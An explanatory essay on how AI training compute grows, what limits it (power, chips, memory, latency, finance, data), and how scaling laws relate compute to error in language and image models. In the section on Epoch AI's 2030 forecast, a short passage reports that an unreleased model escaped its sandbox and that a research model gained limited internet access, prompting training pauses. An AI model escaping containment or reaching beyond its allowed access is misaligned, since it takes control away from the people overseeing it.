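An H100 that draws 1,700 watts and runs at 40% of its peak speed uses about 4 trillionths of a joule per operation. At that rate, a training run the size of Grok 4's would use about 590 million kilowatt-hours. The electricity would cost about $51 million at the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that data centres typically pay. To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 145,000 chips. These would cost some $4 billion at $30,000 each, although the developer could reuse them for later runs.

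Pilz and colleagues found that each year the leading machines performed 1.34 times as many operations per watt as the year before, almost entirely because of more efficient chips. At this rate, the energy per operation halves in about 2.4 years and falls tenfold in about eight. These gains offset only a small part of the growth in training computing, and more power plants are needed to cover most of the rest.

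Until the mid-2000s, engineers could lower the voltage whenever they made transistors smaller, so a chip could hold more transistors and run them faster without getting hotter. Voltages then nearly stopped falling, because transistors leak too much current when the voltage is very low. Designers now gain efficiency mainly by adding circuits that do only the multiplications neural networks need, by using shorter numbers, and by placing memory closer to the processor. Nobody knows how long these gains will last, but designers can't repeat any of them indefinitely.

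### Chip factories and memory

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most leading AI chips. In 2024 the shortage was in packaging, the step in which a factory mounts the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which delivers data much faster than ordinary memory. Wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, were not in short supply. Epoch AI estimated that the two million H100s expected that year would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for the relevant type of wafer.

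TSMC planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month in December 2023 to about 34,000 by the end of 2024, and to increase capacity by 60% a year through 2026. Packaging is hard to expand quickly because a new plant needs specially trained staff and complex machines from many suppliers.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was also scarce. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that manufacturers had already sold nearly all their output up to 2026. Much of the growth in supply came from factories that switched from ordinary DRAM, the memory in phones and personal computers. This switch probably contributed much to the memory shortage of 2026, since a production line that makes HBM can't also make ordinary memory. Making more AI chips therefore makes memory more expensive for everyone else until manufacturers build new factories.

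The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had reported no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Manufacturers can still increase shipments quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips than in the second, and their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

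Training runs are therefore growing twice as fast as chip supply, which can't continue forever. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. The 145,000 chips in the example above are about 1% of that. If run lengths stayed the same and both growth rates held, the largest run's share would double every year and reach 10% in a little over three years. Lengthening runs to as much as a year could delay this by almost two years.

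One company would struggle to obtain much more than 10% of the world's AI computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of that computing in 2025, for all purposes, and they also need chips to serve customers. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. By about 2030, the largest runs may therefore be unable to grow faster than chip supply.

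### Moving data inside and between sites

No single chip can hold a large model, so developers spread it over many chips, which have to exchange results after each large multiplication. Using measurements from Nvidia's older A100 chip, Epoch AI put the minimum delay at 4.5 millionths of a second to carry out a multiplication and 9.2 millionths to combine the results from eight chips in the same server. Each layer of a language model needs four such multiplications in sequence, and training goes through each layer twice:

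8 × 13.7 millionths of a second ≈ 110 millionths of a second per layer

This delay occurs once for every batch, the group of examples the chips process before adjusting the parameters. A model with 100 layers, trained on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 60 million, needs 250,000 batches. At 11 milliseconds per batch, the delays total about 46 minutes. Adding chips can't shorten this, but it hardly matters in a training run of several months.

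The delay grows as models get more layers and train on more tokens. Larger batches help only until extra examples barely improve each adjustment to the model. In a cluster of hundreds of millions of chips, messages would also have to pass between many servers, raising the delay per layer to about 400 millionths of a second. Epoch AI calculated that such delays would cap training runs at somewhere between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP, at least 6,000 times the size of Grok 4's training run.

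Companies can get around a weak local grid by training one model at several sites. The sites exchange adjustments once per batch, so even over a fibre loop of 11,000 kilometres, with a delay of about a tenth of a second per exchange, they could complete some 240 million batches in 300 days. The volume of data is a bigger problem. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, sending one set of adjustments through a single high-end network switch would take about five seconds and limit a 300-day run to about 3e28 FLOP. But companies can install many switches and fibres in parallel, and Epoch AI expected this to cost little compared with the chips.

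### Who pays for the chips

Spending contributes most of the growth, so a shortage of finance could slow it even if power and chips were plentiful. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, the companies as a group have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings. They can do this for years if lenders expect good returns, but the pace of growth then depends on what lenders and shareholders believe about AI.

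Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of US gross domestic product in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing bill is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic's spending, now almost $40 billion a year, quadrupled annually for three more years, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year by late 2029.

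In August 2026, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's expansion. This is plausible for the next year or two, since customers want more computing than companies can supply. Sustaining fourfold growth until the end of the decade would require an extraordinary rise in revenue, and spending could slow within a few quarters if revenue fell short of expectations. Shortages of power or chips would be easier to foresee, because power plants and chip factories take years to plan and build.

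### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training computing could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each limit would allow:

| Limit | Largest possible training run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power across several sites | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Supply of training data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
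| Delays in moving data | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be possible, 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4. Power was likely to become the tightest limit, followed by chips. Such a run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B's, but Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and the run to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed 24-fold, to about 200 times Llama's 27 megawatts, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

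This forecast covered what supply would allow, and Epoch AI left open whether companies would invest the hundreds of billions of dollars needed. Pilz and colleagues later extended their own trends to June 2030, when the leading machine would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. They also considered power the main constraint. Epoch AI's follow-up report, *What will AI look like in 2030?* (Owen, 2025), again concluded that growth would probably continue and that each obstacle looked surmountable.

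So far, supply has matched or exceeded the forecast. Growing from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP to 2e29 by the end of 2030 requires about threefold growth a year. At the current fivefold rate, a model would reach that level in early 2029. Epoch AI had expected sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. With the largest site close to 1 gigawatt in late 2026 and the record doubling every ten months, a 5-gigawatt site would open in late 2028 and a 9-gigawatt one in mid-2029.

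AI chip production is also growing within the range Epoch AI forecast, 30 to 100% a year. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year while each new generation of chips raises speed per chip by 1.4 to 1.6 times a year, the number of chips grows by roughly 55 to 80%. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would need the equivalent of nearly 20 million H100s. For one company to have that many, the world would need about 100 million, a total it would reach in early 2028 if computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

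Plans for the largest single sites suggest slower growth. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site, xAI's Colossus 2, now has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The largest one planned, Meta's Hyperion, should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would mean doubling about every 11 months. A company may still announce a bigger site, but one that takes two years to build would have to be under way already to open by the end of 2028. Without a bigger site, developers will have to spread more of their training over several sites or accept slower growth.

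Epoch AI's analysis covered physical limits but not deliberate pauses for safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic also paused some of its training that year. OpenAI stopped again in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Nobody could have predicted these pauses from hardware trends, but 11 days is about 7% of the time training compute takes to double, so only much longer or more frequent pauses would change the trend.

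## How more computing lowers error

Computing for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, but error falls much more slowly. For many kinds of task, researchers have found that this formula fits the measurements well:

E = a × C^(−b) + c

E is the error and C is the computing used in training. The last term, c, is the error floor, which remains however much computing a developer adds. A blurred photograph may not show enough detail to identify the object in it, and most sentences could continue in several ways, so even a perfect system would make some mistakes. Wrong labels in the test raise the floor further.

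The other term, a × C^(−b), is the part of the error that more computing can remove. Ten times the computing divides this part by 10^b, so a larger b means a steeper fall. The factor a scales this part and depends on the developer's methods and data, as well as on the unit used to measure computing.

Take an invented system that gets 25% of its answers wrong, with a floor of 5%:

| Computing | Error if b = 0.3 | Error if b = 0.1 |
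|---|---|---|
| 1× | 25% | 25% |
| 10× | 15.0% | 20.9% |
| 100× | 10.0% | 17.6% |
| 1,000× | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| 10,000× | 6.3% | 13.0% |

Halving the error above the floor takes 2^(1/b) times as much computing. At b = 0.1 this is 1,024 times as much, or about 4.3 years of growth at fivefold a year. At b = 0.3 it is about 10 times as much, or 1.4 years. If spending stalled and computing grew only 49% a year through better price-performance, the same halving would take about 17 years at b = 0.1 and nearly six at b = 0.3.

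Researchers usually plot these curves on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so that 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. Taking logarithms of the part above the floor gives

log(E − c) = log a − b × log C

which is a straight line with slope −b. While the error is far above the floor, E itself also looks nearly straight. Then the line bends. In the b = 0.3 column, the first tenfold increase in computing cuts the total error by 40%, but the fourth cuts it by only 17%. Somebody who drew a straight line through the first two points would predict an error of 3.3% at 10,000 times the computing, which is below the floor and therefore impossible.

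### Translation, text, images and speech

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, looked for this pattern in four fields, but varied the amount of training data instead of the amount of computing. For each task, they took a leading network design and split the training set into pieces, each about twice as large as the one before. For each piece, they searched for the network size that gave the lowest error on a separate set of examples. The experiments took roughly 50 years of graphics-chip time.

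| Task | Measure of error | Steepness b | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-to-English translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225× |
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 | 39,000× |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 | 1,600× |
| Naming objects in images | First guess wrong | 0.309 | 9× |
| Naming objects in images | Five guesses all wrong | 0.488 | 4× |
| Transcribing speech | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10× |

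The last column is calculated from b, assuming there is no floor. It does not show which tasks are harder, because halving a loss is not the same as halving a count of mistakes. The two image rows come from the same networks, so the choice of scoring rule alone can change the steepness.

Hestness and colleagues also compared different designs on the same task. Two quite different kinds of network for predicting words had almost the same steepness, and so did two for transcribing speech. Replacing the training algorithm of the character model lowered its error by about 5% at every amount of data. In the formula, better methods reduced a but did not change b. Such a gain is still valuable when the curve is shallow, because at a steepness of 0.094, cutting the error by 5% through more data would take about 1.7 times as much data.

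The power law covered only the middle of the curve. With fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind of object, the image networks did no better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues expected error to reach a floor with enough data, but they had reached it only in toy problems. Small networks levelled off early because they ran out of capacity. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

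Training on more data takes more computing, partly because the best network size grows with the data. For the word models, the number of parameters rose roughly as the 0.69 power of the data. If computing is proportional to parameters times data, it rises roughly as the 1.69 power of the data, so the steepness with respect to computing is 0.066 ÷ 1.69, or about 0.04.

### Kaplan's law and Hoffmann's revision

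In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues directly measured how computing affects error. They trained transformers, the network design behind most current language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They measured error by the loss, in units called nats. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%.

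The loss was proportional to computing raised to the power −0.050 as computing grew about 100-million-fold. Doubling the computing therefore lowered the loss by 3.4%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing. Kaplan and colleagues did not include a minimum loss in their formula, so their exponent describes the total loss, including the part that no model can remove. They pointed out that the trend had to level off eventually because text is never fully predictable.

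They advised developers with ten times the computing to make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. But they noticed a contradiction. Data would grow so slowly that, under their law for data, the loss could not keep falling as fast as their law for computing predicted. The two laws would conflict at about 1e24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Grok 4's training run used several hundred times that much.

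Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that the advice was wrong. They fitted a formula with separate terms for model size and data:

loss = floor + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training data. Since computing is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed amount of computing can reduce one term only by increasing the other. Hoffmann and colleagues found it best to double the data whenever the model doubles in size.

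To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters as an earlier model, Gopher, but used about the same amount of computing. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions in many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

One of the fits behind this result was flawed, but a corrected fit supports the result. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and refitted the formula. They got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, and exponents of 0.35 instead of 0.34 for size and 0.37 instead of 0.28 for data. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla. The new fit gives about 20, which matches the other two methods and the ratio the team used for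 Chinchilla.

Putting the two models into the corrected formula shows what Gopher was short of:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Loss from limited training data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Floor | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Total | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla's total loss is only 1.3% lower, but its loss above the floor is 14% lower. A seemingly negligible difference in total loss can therefore accompany a clear difference in exam scores.

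If a developer balances model size and data well, the corrected exponents imply that the loss above the floor falls with computing at an exponent of αβ ÷ (α + β), or about 0.18. Halving that loss then takes about 49 times the computing, or 2.4 years of fivefold annual growth. This exponent is much more encouraging than Kaplan's 0.05, but mostly because it leaves out the floor, which no amount of computing removes.

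Several flaws explain why Kaplan's advice on model size was wrong. A training program normally makes large adjustments to the parameters at first and smaller ones later. Kaplan's team used the same timetable for every run, and Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short runs look less effective than they could be. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the discrepancy to Kaplan's team not counting the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) corrects the method one step at a time. Counting the last layer's computation brings the exponent for model size to 0.70, fixing the start of the timetable lowers it to 0.60, and tuning the training settings lowers it to 0.52, close to Hoffmann's 0.50. The explanations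 overlap, so it is hard to say how much each flaw contributed, but they all support increasing model size and training data at the same rate.

### Why computing needs matching data

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio stays nearly constant at 20 tokens per parameter because the two exponents, α and β, are nearly equal. The ratio is proportional to computing raised to the power (α − β) ÷ (α + β). A thousandfold increase in computing lowers it by about 16% with the corrected exponents, but would raise it by about 80% with Hoffmann's original ones.

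The best ratio can differ from 20 tokens per parameter. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the best model size grows in proportion to the data in bytes, not tokens, so packing more text into each token changes the ratio. Developers also deliberately train small models for longer than the ratio suggests. Such a model has a higher loss than a well-balanced model with the same training budget, but it is cheaper to run. One model in the European Commission's examples had 12,000 tokens per parameter.

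At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 5e26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, needs about 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. The 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030 would need about 820 trillion tokens. Since parameters and data grow together, fivefold annual growth in computing requires 2.2 times as much data each year, and people don't write text that fast.

If the amount of training data stops growing, the data term in Hoffmann's formula sets a second lower limit on the loss. According to the corrected formula, a model of unlimited size that trained once on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would still have a loss of 1.95. Chinchilla reached almost as low a loss with 70 billion parameters because it trained on more text.

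If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's, they would reach the limit set by the data supply between about mid-2028 and mid-2033. Epoch AI puts that limit between 6e28 and 2e32 FLOP, a wide range because nobody knows exactly how much usable data exists or how well developers can stretch it.

### Repeated and rewritten text

The simplest way to stretch data is to train on the same text several times. The model can then overfit, memorising its examples and getting worse at predicting new text. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters on only 5 billion tokens of web text. They made at least three passes over the text, and the final loss got worse with longer training.

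They then tried synthetic data, using a language model to rewrite each web page as a mathematical explanation, a list of questions and answers, a table or a tutorial. When text was scarce, the rewriting model was the same size as the model being trained and had learned from the same 5 billion tokens, plus 1,000 sample rewrites by a stronger model. At every size, a mixture of original and rewritten text gave a lower loss than the best run on the original text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest.

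This is encouraging because the rewriting model could add very little outside knowledge. Seeing the same facts in several forms presumably helped the models learn them instead of memorising the wording. But 5 billion tokens is several thousand times less than a leading model uses, so we can't tell from this experiment how far rewriting could stretch all the text on the internet.

Roberts and colleagues also studied the case where text is plentiful and computing is the limit, so rewriting has to be worth the computing it uses. A rewriting model with R parameters uses about 4R FLOP per rewritten token to read the original and write the new version. Training a model with N parameters on that token takes 6N FLOP. With a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter and a 22-billion-parameter model in training, rewriting adds about 5% to the computing needed for each rewritten token. If the model in training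 had only 100 million parameters, rewriting a token would take 11 times as much computing as training on it. This helps explain why the best share of rewrites grew with the computing budget, from under 10% at 3e18 FLOP to 32% at 1e22.

The 22-billion-parameter model did better than the model that rewrote its training text on 10 of 16 sources of text, with about a tenth as much training computing, so a rewriter's ability is not a hard limit. However, some of the gains came from what the rewriter had learned in its own training. On mathematics and programs, the best share of rewrites reached 100%, probably because the rewriter had learned from better collections of both than the web pages contained. Rewrites also helped less when Roberts and colleagues started from a different collection of web text.

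### From lower loss to success on a task

When an answer takes many steps, as in the earlier example of a 100-step job, success can improve very differently from loss. Suppose that a task has 20 steps, that one wrong step ruins the answer, and that the error per step has no floor and falls with b = 0.3:

| Computing | Error per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40% | 0.004% |
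| 10× | 20% | 1.2% |
| 100× | 10% | 12% |
| 1,000× | 5% | 36% |
| 10,000× | 2.5% | 60% |
| 100,000× | 1.25% | 78% |
| 1,000,000× | 0.63% | 88% |

The error per step halves with each tenfold increase in computing. Success on the whole task stays near zero, then climbs quickly and levels off in an S-shaped curve. To a tester who compared only the models with 10 and 1,000 times the computing, success would seem to leap from 1% to 36%. If the tester gave marks for each correct step, the score would rise from 80% to 95%, which would look more gradual. The leap is still real for a user who needs the whole answer to be right.

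Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel is All You Need*, observed something similar in networks that read and write text as pictures. As the networks grew from 7.6 million to 458 million parameters, the error per step on text tasks fell smoothly from 17.4% to 3.7%. Accuracy on word problems rose from 3.7% to 78.6% as the networks grew to 130 million parameters, but only when they wrote out their intermediate steps. When they had to answer at once, accuracy stayed near 1%. On another task, networks that answered at once reached 29.2% accuracy, and four times as much training raised this only to 31.1%, while writing out the steps gave 98.1%. More computing can therefore do very little for a network that doesn't write out its steps.

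Larger language models have shown apparent jumps too. According to *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (2026), Wei and colleagues found that models scored close to chance on tasks such as MMLU below about 1e22 FLOP and improved sharply at around 1e23. A smooth fall in error per step could produce this pattern, since in the table a tenfold increase in computing can triple the success rate. But the table assumes that errors at different steps are independent. A model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than the table's figures, and one that misinterprets the question may get every step wrong.

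These curves make it hard to predict task scores from small models, because a score of zero gives little indication of how close a model is to succeeding. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how often a 12-billion-parameter model would solve school mathematics problems. They fitted a power law with a floor to −ln(success rate), using models from the same family trained with less computing. The forecast was reliable only if the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's computing. Even then, the predicted logarithm was off by around 10%. For a true success rate of 5%, an error of that size would give a forecast of about 3.7% or 6.7%.

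Schaeffer and colleagues found a steadier relationship with computing when they used the probability that a model assigns to a correct written solution. The fitted constants barely changed even when the largest model in the fit had 100,000 times less computing than the target model, although the forecasts weren't more accurate overall. They also found that the curve's floor and steepness depend on how many attempts a model gets at each problem, which matters most for writing programs.

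### How well the curves predict larger models

Researchers have tested several scaling laws on models larger than any used to fit them. For spiking language models, whose units exchange pulses somewhat as brain cells do, *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports a predicted loss of 2.74 and a measured loss of 2.76 at ten times the computing. Roberts and colleagues came within 1.1% at 33 times the computing. Chu and colleagues used networks less than a third the size of their largest one to predict its error per step to within 2%.

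These successes are less impressive than they sound, because the errors are percentages of the total loss, which includes the floor. For a model like Chinchilla, an error of 1.1% would be about 0.022 nats, which is 14% of the loss above the floor and nearly as large as the difference between Chinchilla and Gopher. A forecast can be accurate to about 1% and still leave a developer unsure whether the next model will be noticeably better.

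A developer can also get good predictions along one path and poor ones away from it. If every model in a study trains on exactly 20 tokens per parameter, the size term and the data term shrink together. With equal exponents, the formula becomes

loss = floor + (A + B ÷ 20^α) ÷ N^α

and the measurements reveal only the sum in the brackets. Very different values of A and B fit equally well, but they give different answers about what happens with 200 tokens per parameter. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, devised a test for this problem and applied it to 24 published studies. Thirteen failed, though most missed the threshold by less than a factor of four, which makes their estimates weak but not useless. In the team's own experiments, studies with more varied ratios predicted new models better in 97.3%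 of comparisons. Those models had at most 77 million parameters, so the size of the effect in leading models is unknown.

Forecasts about synthetic data have gone wrong as well. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2026 projection by Qin and colleagues that paraphrased text would stop helping models with more than 7 billion parameters. But the 22-billion-parameter model built by Roberts and colleagues did clearly better with rewrites than without. The rewrites differed in style from plain paraphrases, so this wasn't an exact test of the projection, but it is a good reason to distrust limits based only on small models.

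A curve that changes steepness is the hardest to extrapolate. Kaplan and colleagues found a visible lump where the best network went from one layer to two, and left the one-layer networks out of their fits. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend among their larger models. Researchers can describe such a curve with a broken power law, a series of straight stretches on logarithmic axes joined by bends. This works well once the measurements extend past a bend, but earlier measurements contain no sign of it. Suppose error starts at 20% and falls with b = 0.3 up to 1,000 times the computing, and with b = 0.1 after that. Somebody who measured only the first stretch would predict an error of 0.3% at a million times the computing, but the true figure would be 1.3%.

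### What theory explains

The most common explanation for the power law is based on how often different patterns occur in the data. Text contains a few very frequent patterns and an enormous number of rare ones. If the k-th most common pattern appears in proportion to k^(−1−s), and a model learns patterns in order of frequency, then the error remaining after it has learned n of them is the sum of the frequencies of the rest, which is proportional to n^(−s). The steepness of this power law depends on the data, which would explain why Hestness found different exponents for text, speech and images.

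Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that for language models the exponents come from the network instead. A language model's last operation, softmax, turns scores into probabilities. As these get closer to the right probabilities, the signal used to adjust the model's parameters fades, and the remaining error falls only as training time to the power −1/3. A separate argument about how networks store and combine information gives the same exponent for model size. Since model size and data each grow as the square root of computing, the loss above the floor should fall as computing to the power −1/6.

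With an exponent of one-sixth, halving the loss above the floor takes 64 times the computing, or 2.6 years if computing grows fivefold a year. The corrected Hoffmann fit gives a similar figure, 49 times, and its exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 are also near one-third. The agreement is promising, but Liu and Gore say that their hypothesis needs more verification. They chose their exponents before fitting the published data, which is a better test than adjusting them freely, but exponents somewhat above or below one-third would probably fit almost as well.

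If the power law comes from rare patterns, a developer who is running out of text needs new text that contains them. Liu and Gore instead think that training depends more on the number of steps than on the amount of unique text, and that going over good, varied data again could reduce the loss further. The overfitting that Roberts and colleagues measured is evidence against simply repeating text, at least for a small collection, and their success with rewrites suggests that variety matters.

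Neither explanation predicts the factor a or the floor for a new task, so developers still have to measure them. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review of the theory, describes a substantial gap between what researchers can prove about these networks and what they see in practice. Because both explanations concern loss, neither can predict which tasks a model with a given loss will be able to do.

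## Recognising objects in images

Researchers can measure error in object recognition directly, without relying on a loss. In the simplest version of the task, a system receives a photograph and must choose one label, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine", from a fixed list.

The best-known test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It has about 1.28 million pictures for training and 50,000 more for checking. The top-1 error is the share of those 50,000 whose label isn't the system's first choice. The top-5 error counts a picture as wrong only if its label is missing from the system's five best guesses, which is fairer when a picture shows several things. "Error" below means top-1 error unless stated otherwise.

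For most of the 2010s, the leading image networks were convolutional. Such a network has many small filters, each a grid of perhaps 3 × 3 weights. The network places a filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each brightness value by the weight above it and adds up the products, then repeats this at each of the remaining positions. A filter with negative weights on the left and positive ones on the right gives a large result wherever a dark area borders a brighter one to its right. Because the same filter covers the whole picture, a network that has learned to detect a wheel in one corner can detect one anywhere.

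### AlexNet: an old method with new data and chips

Convolutional networks date from the 1980s but became the standard method only after *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network now known as AlexNet. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a version of AlexNet had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. On images from the 2010 contest, Krizhevsky and colleagues report a top-1 error of 37.5% and a top-5 error of 17.0%, although the abstract on the conference website gives 39.7% and 18.9%.

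The method used shared filters and a type of neuron that made training faster. ImageNet had enough examples to train a network with 60 million parameters. It had nearly 1,300 pictures per category, far more than the roughly 25 that Hestness's image networks needed to do better than guessing.

AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips in five to six days. According to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), graphics chips at first ran such networks 5 to 15 times faster than ordinary processors, and by 2012 more than 35 times faster. On ordinary processors, AlexNet's training would have taken about half a year. A researcher could have waited that long once, but not for each of the many trial runs needed to get a new network working.

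The credit can't be divided into percentages, because each ingredient depended on the others. Researchers with slow processors had to use smaller networks or fewer pictures, and a large network trained on a small collection would have memorised it. The result fits both Moravec's emphasis on hardware and McCarthy's on methods.

### 300 million pictures

Over the next five years chips got faster and networks larger, but most researchers still trained on the same million or so pictures. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tried a collection about 250 times as large, Google's internal JFT-300M, with 300 million pictures in 18,291 categories. That was too many to label by hand, so software assigned the labels from web pages and users' behaviour. About 20% of the labels were wrong. For example, some pictures of tortoise-shell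 glasses were labelled "tortoise".

A network with 101 layers was trained on 50 graphics chips for about two months, then trained further on ImageNet. Its ImageNet error was 20.8%, compared with 22.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone. On a test of locating objects with boxes, the score rose from 34.3 to 37.4. Across several visual tasks, performance rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each tenfold increase in data gave roughly the same gain.

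The gain on ImageNet was small. At the rate of improvement Hestness and colleagues measured for ImageNet, 250 times as many pictures should have cut the error more than fivefold, to about 4%. The comparison isn't exact, since the extra pictures had noisy labels and different categories. Sun and colleagues also found that larger networks gained more from the extra data. On the object-finding test, a 152-layer network gained 3 points from the larger collection, while a 50-layer network gained 1.87. Sun and colleagues suspected that performance had levelled off in an earlier experiment with 100 million pictures because the networks were too small.

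### A power law that flattens at both ends

Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) varied network size, data and computing together in *Scaling Vision Transformers*. They used vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels, for example, becomes 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. The networks had between 5 million and 2 billion parameters, and the largest dataset had 3 billion automatically labelled pictures.

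One of their tests measured how well a trained network could learn new categories from a few examples. They froze the network's parameters and fitted only a simple final layer, using ten ImageNet pictures per category. After training on about 16 billion pictures, counting repeats, two of the networks got these shares of the ImageNet test right:

| Different pictures in training | Network with 5.5 million parameters | Network with 303 million parameters |
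|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 51.6% | 67.2% |
| 300 million | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| 1 billion | 52.2% | 81.0% |
| 3 billion | 52.1% | 81.5% |

The small network gained almost nothing from more varied data, while the large one gained 14 points, mostly from the first tenfold increase. With only 30 million pictures, the large network reached 72.2% after a tenth of the training and then got worse because it was overfitting. As with language models, extra computing has to go into both a larger network and more data.

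When Zhai and colleagues plotted only the best network at each level of computing, error followed a power law over more than two orders of magnitude of computing, but flattened at both ends. Their formula adds one constant, d, to the general one for error and computing:

E = a × (C + d)^(−b) + c

The other letters have the same meaning as before, and the floor, c, produces the flattening at high computing.

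The constant d makes the curve flatten at low levels of computing. Without it, the predicted error would grow without limit as C approached zero, although error can't exceed 100%. A system that guesses among 1,000 equally common categories gets 99.9% of its answers wrong, so the predicted error at C = 0, a × d^(−b) + c, should be about 99.9%. When C is much larger than d, d has little effect on the predicted error.

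The largest network in "Scaling Vision Transformers" had an ImageNet error of 9.55% after further training on the full ImageNet training set, a record at the time. With one labelled picture per category, it got 69.5% right, more than AlexNet did with over a thousand per category. Learning from few examples is arguably a bigger practical gain than the record, since most people who need a recogniser for machine parts or plant diseases have few labelled pictures.

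### Learning from captions

Many newer systems learn from captions instead of category labels. In CLIP, developers train an image network and a text network together on captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture and its own caption get similar outputs. To classify a picture, the software compares it with a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the system was not trained on ImageNet's labels. MaMMUT, a related method, also trains the system to write the caption.

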